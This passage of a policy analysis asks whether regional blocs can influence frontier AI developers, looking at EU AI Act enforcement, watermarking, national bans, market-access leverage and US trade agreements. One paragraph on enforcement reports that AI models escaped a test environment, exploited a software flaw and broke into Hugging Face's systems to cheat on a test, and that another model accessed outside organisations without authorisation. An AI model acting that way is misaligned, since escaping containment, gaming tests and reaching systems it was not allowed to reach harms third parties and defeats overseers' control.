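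The two studies can both be right, because a company can easily add a section for Europeans to its privacy policy but might prefer to set up its website's connections to suppliers only once. Large companies also responded to the GDPR in opposite ways. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide in 2018. Facebook changed its terms to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American company, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. Many of those users lived in ASEAN, African Union and OAS countries.

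### The model or the paperwork

Researchers forecast the AI Act's effect abroad well before it passed. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022 that companies would probably extend some of its requirements worldwide, particularly for medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought this less likely where markets are regional, as with credit scoring. The draft Act did not then class foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, as high-risk, but they thought developers might change these models anyway so that those products would comply. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* was more sceptical, predicting worldwide consequences but only a limited Brussels effect.

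The argument has since moved to the most capable models, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. In an April 2026 article, the researcher Joel Christoph argued that the GDPR spread because companies that had rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data had no reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. Christoph thinks AI is different because building the model is the expensive part, the same model can serve every market, and a company can cheaply vary the risk assessments and disclosures that go with it.

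Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety organisation, had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which they can follow to show that they comply with the Act, will treat it as their worldwide baseline. This is because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

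Frankenreiter found that many companies treated EU and non-EU users differently under the GDPR, which weakens the first half of Christoph's contrast. If privacy compliance was also fairly divisible, AI is a less special case than Christoph suggests, and the Brussels effect was weaker to begin with. The two writers' views are closer than they look, though, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules may eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. They then disagree about how much of the Code forces a developer to alter a model, which varies from duty to duty.

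### Which duties a developer can confine to one market

Documents are the easiest thing for a developer to confine to Europe, but it may still prefer a single set. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), which predates the article on divisibility, describes a compliance team deciding whether to write a report only for Europe or one that other regulators could also use. If the AI Office required a standard summary of each evaluation, stating the version tested, the testers' access, the methods and the hazards covered, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it without ordering a new test. If the Office accepts reports in any format, other governments will design their own templates and the team may end up preparing five different packages. Christoph adds that this logic works best for countries that import AI, as nearly all members of the three regional organisations do.

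Safety tests are harder to confine to one market. When a developer checks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the result holds wherever people use the model, even if the developer reports it only in Europe. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety process applies before a company releases a new high-risk model on the EU market or significantly updates an existing one. A company could therefore delay its European launch and sell an untested model elsewhere in the meantime. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld from the EU models that handle images, citing regulatory uncertainty.

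The Code also asks signatories to reduce risks to an acceptable level before they proceed, and the methods for doing so differ greatly in how much they affect users outside Europe. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives filtering the training data and staging access to the model as examples. Removing virology papers from the training data changes the model for everyone, unless the developer pays for a second training run. Releasing a new model to European customers in stages does not affect customers elsewhere. Developers have some choice of method, so they can often use one whose effects are easier to confine to Europe.

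A developer could also make two versions by adjusting the model after training, which is much cheaper than training it twice, but it would then have to pay to run both. Slaughter and May's lawyers write that serving different models in different regions is often "prohibitively compute-intensive". One likely reason is that a shared model lets the same servers handle peak demand in different regions at different times. Suppose Europe and the Americas each need 100 machines at their own busiest hour and 40 at the other's (all invented figures). Two separate pools would need 200 machines in total, about 43 percent more than the 140 needed for a shared pool.

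This cost is part of L, the cost of a separate version, and it makes a worldwide change more attractive. The effect is weaker for a small market, because the few extra machines it needs cost little compared with a developer's whole fleet. A filter that runs alongside the model hardly raises L, since the company can switch it on according to the user's location. But locating users is not always easy, as Anthropic found under the American licensing order of June 2026.

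If a member state wrote the requests in ASEAN's guides into law word for word, developers would probably respond with local documents and a local filter. A law that required a test result, or banned the model from having a specific ability, would be much harder to satisfy in one country alone.

If the Brussels effect is strong enough that developers already apply the EU's rules worldwide, people in Manila and Nairobi benefit, but a regional organisation that copies those rules adds nothing under the counterfactual test. A regional rule could still matter if it required something the EU does not, such as safety tests in Swahili. It could also matter by increasing the number of countries with the same requirement until developers no longer find it worthwhile to keep a separate, less safe version for the remaining markets.

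### The first months of enforcement

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 24 August, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about duties such as evaluation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in Europe, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

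The most sensitive requests concern two incidents from the summer. In one, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

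Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. These questions concern how a laboratory in California conducts its tests, so a European regulator is at least trying to influence development itself. The companies could choose what to hand over until 2 August, after which the Office could require more.

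Whether the law reaches that far is uncertain, and no court has yet decided the point. As Constantin notes, lawyers argue that the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If they are right, the AI Office can require evidence about a model as a condition of sale but cannot police what happens inside a laboratory beforehand. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the model was already on sale when it escaped, because the duties on providers of the most capable models continue after release.

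Slaughter and May's lawyers see a risk that the Act reaches too far in some cases and not far enough in others. It covers foreign providers of AI systems when someone uses the output in the EU, so a single picture made in India and shared on European social media could in theory bring the system's provider under the law. The Commission's guidelines say incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own, but do not make clear how a provider would prove that. The Act's computing threshold may also miss some capable models. A "student" model that learns from a stronger model's outputs can gain much of the stronger model's ability with far less computing, and may escape the stricter duties unless the Commission designates it individually.

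Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that repeated delays have weakened the Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the EU's earlier technology laws spread when few people outside the industry were paying attention. The autumn's requests for documents show that the AI Office is willing to begin enforcement, but they are several steps short of a fine. A company that doubts it will ever be fined has less reason to change its model.

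### One change that a developer made worldwide

The clearest case of a developer changing its models because of the Act concerns watermarks rather than safety tests. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to building these marks into every Claude model launched in the EU from that date, and to applying them wherever it offers Claude. Models released earlier have a transition period. The page gives the company's legal obligations as one reason for the marks, so readers need not guess whether European law influenced the decision.

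Images and other files from Claude carry signed data about their origin. Its text carries a hidden pattern that Anthropic says survives copying and light editing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026). Slaughter and May's lawyers say that such watermarks generally work by slightly influencing which word fragments the model chooses, and that Anthropic's method seems to do the same. Anthropic is therefore releasing its new models in a different form, which counts as shaping development. But a watermark does not make a model less able to help a criminal, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company changed what the model learns.

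Slaughter and May's lawyers suggest that Anthropic may have acted worldwide mainly to save computing power, since running marked and unmarked versions in different regions would be expensive. They offer this as a reason to doubt the Brussels effect, but Bradford's theory relies on the cost of keeping two versions. The Act's wide reach is a better rival explanation. Text that Claude writes for someone in Brazil may reach a reader in Portugal, so marking everything may be the safest way to obey the law in Europe. A Brazilian or Vietnamese law could work the same way if it covered output used in the country, wherever the provider produced it.

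The marking also exceeds the Act's requirements by covering text that Claude has only proofread, which the law exempts, as Stan points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026). Anthropic apparently preferred one rule for all text to different rules by type of use, let alone by country. It accepted some user discontent in doing so. Slaughter and May's briefing describes anger at the idea that a watermark could affect what the model writes, although experts have rejected claims that it makes the writing worse, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

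There is no comparably clear public case of a developer retraining a model or adding a test for dangerous abilities because of the Act. Such changes may have happened without being publicly linked to the Act, since companies rarely explain why they add a test. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have tightened their test environments after the summer's incidents, but both had strong reasons to do so before any letter arrived from Brussels. One example of a worldwide change is enough to show that the second premise can hold for AI models, though that example involves a rule with a deadline and fines, in a market of 450 million people.

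### A voluntary code with a statute behind it

Defenders of regional guidance might point to the Code of Practice as proof that frontier developers follow voluntary texts. The Code is formally non-binding, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. According to CSET, its safety chapter sets a standard "far beyond current industry practices". If companies accept such a standard in a voluntary European document, they might accept some commitments in an ASEAN one.

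The EU's code of practice differs from the expanded ASEAN guide in what happens to a company that refuses to follow it. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025 but remained subject to the AI Act. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show its compliance in another way. A company that ignores the ASEAN guide has no underlying law to comply with, except where a member state has passed its own.

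Signing the Code does not fully protect a company either. The European Commission tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Slaughter and May's lawyers expect signatories to gain some goodwill and a ready-made defence, and think that companies outside the Code will be at greater risk unless they have good arguments for their own approach. They also see companies under pressure to sign, both from the AI Office and because competitors have signed. Competitors' example could also encourage companies to adopt a regional guide, but the Office's pressure depends on its power to investigate.

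That power also lets the AI Office influence how companies interpret what they signed. Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to consider deploying a riskier model if competitors have already done so. Uuk's newsletter describes a July 2026 meeting at which the Office told signatories they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and proper procedures. This advice, which concerns the decision to release a model, came two weeks before the Office gained the power to enforce the Act.

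Some of the Code's content would probably exist without the statute. Several signatories had already published safety frameworks and promised in Seoul to set limits on acceptable risk. The statute accounts for what the Code adds to those promises and for how faithfully companies carry it out. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) argues that the Code's success will depend on the political will and capacity to enforce it. If that is true of a text backed by a regulator and possible fines, companies' willingness to sign it is weak evidence of how they would treat guidance that has neither.

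The regional organisations could copy the Code's design. A member state could pass a law that imposes a general duty to test powerful models and accepts compliance with the ASEAN or African Union guide as one way of meeting it. Vietnam could do this by amending its AI law, and Kenya's Senate could add such a clause to the bill before it. Governments in a region could then agree on the technical details once and update them without returning to parliament. The regional text would still be soft law, but a developer that ignored it would have to satisfy the Vietnamese or Kenyan regulator in another way or stop selling there.

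## Market access as leverage over developers

The third premise of the indirect route is that losing the members' markets would cost a developer more than complying with their rules. Even if Vietnam wrote ASEAN's requests into its AI law, a developer could refuse to comply and accept the consequences. The government's deployment leverage, its power to bargain over access, therefore depends on how much the developer earns in Vietnam and how likely the developer thinks the government is to act.

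### What a threat of exclusion is worth

The profit a developer would lose if a bloc closed its markets, M, is s × m × R. R is the developer's annual revenue, s is the bloc's share of that revenue, and m is the gross margin, the part of each dollar left after the direct cost of serving customers. As before, p is the chance of exclusion as the developer sees it. The developer complies when

cost of the cheapest form of compliance < p × s × m × R.

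It changes the model everywhere only if doing so also costs less than making a local version.

Anthropic's figures are the easiest to work with because it published detailed accounts when it filed to go public. Its revenue from July to September was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four such quarters give annual revenue, R, of about $68 billion. If the margin, m, is 50 percent, a bloc that supplies 2 percent of revenue and has a 5 percent chance of acting puts $34 million at risk. A bloc that supplies 20 percent and has a 50 percent chance of acting puts $3.4 billion at risk, a hundred times as much. The margin, shares and probabilities are illustrative.

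The margin is at least a reasonable guess. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates it at about 44 percent for the second quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure, but warns that this ratio does not establish a gross margin because the spending covers more than serving customers.

An average margin may also misstate the loss from one market. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. While capacity is that scarce, a developer shut out of one region loses less than M, because it can use the same machines for other customers or rent fewer of the expensive ones. A developer with more machines than its customers need still has to pay for them, so it loses nearly all of the region's revenue.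 Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing, so it could move from a shortage of capacity to an excess.

To avoid an expected loss of $34 million, a developer might write documents, add a local filter and run tests in several new languages, but it would not accept much delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent (another invented figure), holding it back worldwide for a month would cost about $140 million in profit.

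With soft law alone, p is close to zero, because none of the three organisations can order a model out of a market. A guide can raise p only by prompting governments to acquire or use that power. Even then, a government acting alone threatens only the revenue a developer earns in its country.

### Revenue and use by region

Developers publish little about revenue by country. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's filing. Any single foreign bloc therefore probably supplies less than the 20 percent share in the example above.

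Use is much more international than revenue. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). It also listed the thirty countries with the largest shares of use, based on a million conversations from August 2025. The United States had 21.6 percent of use but about two-thirds of revenue. The remaining 78.4 percent of use corresponded to a third of revenue, or about 0.43 points of revenue per percentage point of foreign use. The table applies that ratio to each bloc, with the same R and m as before.

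| Bloc, with its members in the top thirty | Share of Claude use | Estimated share of revenue | Profit from one year of sales | Amount at risk if p is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN: Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Philippines, Singapore | 5.8% | 2.5% | $850 million | $43 million |
| African Union: Nigeria, Egypt, South Africa | 1.8% | 0.8% | $270 million | $14 million |
| OAS without the United States: Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina | 8.2% | 3.5% | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
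| EU: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Netherlands | 9.2% | 3.9% | $1.3 billion | $66 million |

These are rough estimates. They leave out members below the top thirty, including 21 of the EU's 27, and the usage data cover free and Pro accounts but not business use. They also give a conversation in Lagos the same weight as one in Berlin, which probably overstates the poorer blocs' shares. Anthropic (2025) found that use per person was about 0.7 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in income per person, and spending probably rises with income too. The shares can also change quickly. India's fell from 7.2 percent in August 2025 to 5.8 percent that November, according to Anthropic's *India Brief*.

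Even if the EU's true share is twice the estimate, p accounts for at least as much of its advantage over Southeast Asia as s does. The European Commission has begun to enforce its rules, and its maximum fine for a company with Anthropic's revenue would be about $2 billion, more than the estimated yearly profit from the six countries. A smaller bloc could write the same fine into its law, but a developer with few local assets might leave rather than pay.

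A single customer can bring a developer more revenue than a whole region. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of about 5 percent each, twice the estimated share for the five Southeast Asian countries combined.

### Users who bring in little money now

Many people in these regions use AI without paying for it. Almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users lived outside the United States and Canada, and only about 5 percent of all users paid, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Advertising also earns less from users abroad. Pinterest, the article's example, makes $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If ChatGPT's advertising had the same gap, losing a million users abroad would cost OpenAI about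 as much as losing 27,000 American users.

OpenAI nevertheless wants these users. It sells a cheaper plan for about $5 a month in markets such as India, and it has opened ChatGPT to advertisers in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* reports that advertisers outside the United States supply a growing share of the company's advertising revenue. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that use in the second quarter of 2026 grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, all OAS members, rose furthest in its ranking of countries by use per person.

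A developer may make concessions to stay in a small market if that market is growing quickly. Suppose a market yields $100 million in profit this year and that profit grows by half every year. A developer that expected to be excluded for five years would weigh the loss of about $1.3 billion against the cost of complying. A block of a few weeks would cost it very little of that, unless users switched to a rival and stayed.

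India is the strongest example of a market with this kind of promise. It had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users before its AI summit in February 2026, more than any country except the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. This user base probably helped India obtain the New Delhi pledges without threatening anyone. India belongs to none of the three organisations, and no member of ASEAN or the African Union has a comparable number of users.

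### Grok in Southeast Asia

Three ASEAN governments carried out a threat of exclusion in January 2026 by blocking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They acted after Grok let people on the social network X turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia ordered a temporary block on 10 January (Business Today, *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval*, 2026), becoming the first country to deny access to Grok (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines within a week.

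The governments relied on national powers. Indonesia's communications ministry used a 2020 regulation that bars online services from carrying or facilitating prohibited content. Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices demanding effective safeguards, then imposed the block after finding from the company's replies that it relied mainly on users to report abuse.

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would conditionally restore access, after X Corp committed in writing to obey Indonesian law. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists the steps the company said it had taken: stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and procedures for handling incidents. Indonesia's ministry kept Grok under supervision.

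In mid-January, while the blocks in Southeast Asia were in force, X stopped users worldwide from using Grok's account on the network to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It blocked users from generating such pictures from scratch only in countries where they were illegal. These were changes to the product, and there is no public sign that xAI retrained the underlying model.

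It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to the worldwide change. X had restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers the day before Indonesia acted, and in the following days Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. The written commitment to Indonesia is easier to attribute to the block there, since the ministry made it a condition of restoring the service.

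The ASEAN guide seems to have played no part. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, Indonesia's ministry described the conditional return as a measured step in law enforcement and tied it to domestic regulations. The three governments acted within days of each other without any ASEAN decision. A developer that expects neighbouring countries to copy the first country's block should include its revenue from them in s, so this example may make the next threat from the region somewhat more effective.

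This threat was unusually credible because people could see the harm without testing the model, the ministries already had the legal power to act, and Indonesians could still use ChatGPT or Gemini. A similar threat would be less credible if it were used to demand tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, since that harm isn't visible without testing, or if it covered all the leading chatbots at once, since users would lose those alternatives.

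### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT dealt more directly with training. On 30 March the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company shut off ChatGPT there. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, lacked a clear legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages. In April it set conditions for ChatGPT's return, and the service resumed on 28 April.

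OpenAI's changes varied in geographic reach. Users in Italy had to confirm their age. People across Europe could fill in a form to object to OpenAI training on their personal data. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

That setting changed what data later models could learn from, so if the order caused it, the order shaped development. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of earlier work, not from the Italian ban. OpenAI had an interest in denying the ban's influence, but a feature for every user does take time to build. The order may have hastened the release, but the European objection form is better evidence of its influence.

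Italy's leverage also extended beyond its own market, because authorities in other European countries enforce the same regulation. Two weeks after the order, they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. ASEAN members have no such common law, so an Indonesian regulator cannot count on its Thai counterpart having the same grounds to act.

### Products that companies keep out

A developer can also respond to a rule by staying out of the market. Google left out the EU when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023. In June it postponed a planned European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information. Google launched Bard there in July with more privacy controls. The delay gave the regulator some influence because Google wanted to enter the market.

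Brazil, an OAS member, had a similar dispute with Meta. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October.

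The Brazilian order shaped development slightly by affecting which data Meta could train on. The concession covered Brazilians' data, and Meta did not have to offer the same terms elsewhere. The authority was enforcing Brazil's data protection law, and the OAS framework gave it no additional power over the company.

The possibility of withdrawal limits what a bloc can demand. A developer will leave when complying with a rule costs more than M, even if it is certain that the government will enforce the rule. On the estimates above, the limit is about $850 million a year for ASEAN members acting together. Kenya was not among the top thirty countries by Claude use, so its share was at most 0.5 percent. By the same conversion, its limit is about $70 million a year. If the bill before Kenya's Senate imposed duties costing more than that, a company in Anthropic's position would do better to withdraw.

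Withdrawal also hurts the country that imposed the rule. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that firms with inferior AI may lose business to foreign rivals, and governments may fall behind attackers who use better systems. A developer that knows this will lower its estimate of p. The Indonesian and Italian blocks each lasted less than a month, so they give little indication of how long a government could tolerate losing a system that its hospitals and banks depend on.

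### Models that nobody can withdraw

Excluding a developer from a market can cut off its service, but it does not stop people from running its open-weight models themselves. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app was no longer available in Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them on their own machines.

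Other companies can also serve an open-weight model or build it into their products. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, came close to the frontier in the British and American hacking test. According to Sacra, the American company Fireworks offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States, and the coding tool Cursor based one of its own models on an earlier Kimi. If Indonesia blocked Moonshot's website, a firm in Jakarta could keep using Kimi through Fireworks or Cursor. Moonshot would lose some subscriptions, but it earns nothing from copies that people run themselves unless its licence requires payment.

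A government can still regulate the companies that host a model and tell banks and hospitals which models they may use. These rules give it some control over local use but little over the developer, which has already trained and released the model. They could influence the developer's next model if enough customers wanted one that complied.

Open-weight models can also make a bloc's threat to drop a closed model more credible, by giving it something to switch to. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that near-frontier Chinese models are available at very low cost. If a Thai ministry can move its chatbot to one of these within a month, Anthropic or OpenAI has more reason to believe the ministry would give up theirs. Leicht is more doubtful about open models as a substitute, noting that they are usually a generation behind and that Chinese companies may stop releasing them. They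 are probably good enough for translating forms but too weak for defending a power grid.

This extra leverage could undermine safety, because a bloc that drives out a closed model when its developer refuses a test may send users to an open-weight model that has had less testing and whose safeguards anyone can remove. To avoid this, the bloc would have to apply the same test to hosted versions of open-weight models, which means finding a company in its jurisdiction to hold responsible.

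### Buying together

Governments can also refuse to buy a product without banning it. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories for a set period, to give their own suppliers a market, particularly in robotics and critical infrastructure. But a group of governments could use the same method to set safety conditions for American and Chinese developers.

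Joint procurement raises p in the formula far more than s. Suppose five ASEAN governments together would spend $200 million a year with one developer, and will certainly choose another bidder if it refuses to publish safety tests in their languages. At a margin of 50 percent, refusing costs the developer $100 million. That is more than twice the $43 million at risk when it sees a 5 percent chance of losing all five countries in the table. This threat would also be easier for the governments to carry out, because private users would keep their access.

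A procurement condition gives governments leverage over a developer only if another bidder accepts it. If every leading developer refuses, the governments have to drop the condition or use a weaker model. The condition, such as a required test result, must also be hard for a developer to meet by making a separate edition for governments.

Trade law leaves governments room to request test results from bidders for public contracts. Brookings warns that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement limits discrimination against foreign suppliers, although it has security exceptions. But Singapore is the only ASEAN member that has joined the agreement, and requesting test results from every bidder does not discriminate by nationality.

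Holding the group together would be harder, because one government could accept a private discount and drop the condition. Brookings recommends that members lose access to shared projects if they stop contributing, and that a supermajority take the main decisions so that no single member can block them. ASEAN's consensus rule makes supermajority decisions difficult, though a smaller group of its members could sign their own purchasing agreement.

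Leicht proposes a related arrangement in which governments negotiate long-term framework agreements with developers, covering the government's own supply and setting conditions for contracts with private firms. Leicht wants to secure reliable access at a fair price, but the same agreements could include a testing clause. If the parties took the clause's wording from an ASEAN guide, the developer would be contractually bound to run the tests, and the governments could sue or stop paying if it didn't.

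## Dependence on the United States and China, and the replies

Several governments buying together can threaten a developer with the loss of a contract, but the developer's home government can threaten them in return. The last premise of the indirect route is that neither this pressure nor the members' own need for the models cancels their threat to the developer. Leicht gives the fullest argument against this premise.

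### Leicht's argument

Leicht wrote in early 2026 for safety campaigners who hope to reach American and Chinese laboratories through other countries' laws. The argument has four premises:

1. Foreign rules change what technology companies do mainly when officials settle them with few politicians or voters watching.
2. Politicians and voters now watch AI closely, and Washington watches foreign rules that affect its technology companies.
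3. When a foreign rule becomes burdensome, the US government will defend its developers and the other country will give way.
4. Middle powers' experts, money and political goodwill therefore do more good on deployment and resilience.

The claim that rules spread best when they attract little political attention is an interpretation of a short history. Leicht's example is the GDPR, which companies had built into their systems before much political opposition formed. The law attracted plenty of attention in Brussels, where members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments amid heavy lobbying. It drew little attention from American voters, which is closer to what Leicht means, but Bradford attributes the same success to market size and the cost of running two versions.

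The claim about attention is much better supported. India hosted a world summit on AI in February 2026, President Trump signed an accord with six companies that September, and President Macron hosted the November meeting that produced the Paris Call.

The claim that Washington will defend its developers is partly a forecast. The US government has a record of opposing foreign digital taxes and data rules, but it has had few occasions to oppose a foreign duty to test models. Leicht also predicts that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies, and that a developer facing a burdensome demand from Brussels would ask Washington for help. The AI Office has since begun enforcement but has not fined anyone, so that prediction is still untested.

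The advice to concentrate on deployment is a judgement about priorities. Leicht expects criminals to exploit AI early in rich countries whose governments have prepared less than the US government, and argues that these governments should pay for defences because they can't control the models. They also risk losing jobs and tax revenue to American laboratories, whose profits they can't easily tax. Leicht adds that campaigners lose influence at home when they ask their country to use its bargaining power for a global cause, and that the label "European-style" harms safety proposals in the United States.

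The choice is not always so stark. Testing whether a model's safeguards work in Malay helps a Malaysian ministry decide whether to use the model, and shows the developer any problems it needs to fix. Leicht also suggests that middle powers that grow stronger by pursuing their own interests might one day influence development.

### What the US trade agreements forbid

Washington has written some of its objections to foreign digital rules into trade agreements. It signed one with Malaysia in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on the AI Safety Network in the same city. The text appears in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Under its digital clauses, Malaysia must:

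- impose no digital services tax that discriminates against American companies "in law or in fact";
- refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services;
- consult Washington before making a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests";
- not require American companies to transfer or give access to a particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.

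None of these clauses mentions AI or safety tests. A Malaysian law requiring every developer, whatever its nationality, to publish test results would probably comply with them, and a footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest.

Other designs would be riskier. A law that applied only above a high computing threshold would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies. The clause on digital services lacks the words "in law or in fact", so Malaysia could argue that an unequal effect is not discrimination, but the United States might disagree. A rule requiring developers to let Malaysian officials test a model before release might count as demanding access to a technology. The agreement allows a regulator to obtain source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or examination, but this exception may not cover routine testing of every model. The agreement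 also exempts government procurement from the ban on demanding technology, so a ministry could still require tests in its contracts.

The agreement creates no tribunal. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The United States also keeps the right to impose new tariffs over unfair trade practices or national security, so complying would give Malaysia little protection.

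Other ASEAN members have made similar promises. The table draws partly on *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by CCIA, an American technology lobby group. The details for Indonesia and for the Thai and Vietnamese frameworks come from Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* and Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* (2025).

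| Country | Text | Main digital promise | Services more generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Agreement, October 2025 | No discrimination against American digital services | The United States receives any commitment Malaysia makes to partners outside ASEAN |
| Cambodia | Agreement, October 2025 | The same | No new barriers that treat American suppliers worse than others |
| Indonesia | Agreement, February 2026 | The same | The same as Cambodia, and Indonesia must address existing barriers |
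| Thailand | Framework, October 2025 | No discriminatory digital services tax | Left to later negotiation |
| Vietnam | Framework, October 2025 | No promise on digital taxes by November 2025 | Left to later negotiation |

CCIA lists ten full agreements of this kind, all of which include a promise not to discriminate against American digital services. Besides the three in Southeast Asia, four are with OAS members (Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala) and none is with an African Union member. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

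The legal position became less certain on 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led many of these governments to negotiate. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* relays a report that Malaysia's trade minister then said the pact was no longer in force. But The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it in June as unratified. In July the same minister promised to consult MPs before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described Indonesia's agreement as "proposed" in October.

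US trade pressure has continued since the court ruling. The US trade office was preparing new country-specific duties, partly to replace the ones the court struck down, according to Reuters' *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) argues that the technology clauses in Indonesia's deal are likely to endure even if the tariff terms weaken, and could change how the country chooses its suppliers. Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and, Wong (2025) reports, to use only telecoms suppliers that meet security standards agreed in consultation with Washington. Such clauses could make it harder for a government to turn to Chinese technology, which would weaken its threat to leave an American developer.

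### Complaints, tariffs and who bears the cost

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute that favours stronger AI regulation, cites a mapping of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. The Centre does not say who compiled it. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, published a *Map* that covers similar submissions but counts hundreds of rules in more than 60 jurisdictions, so it may be a different mapping.

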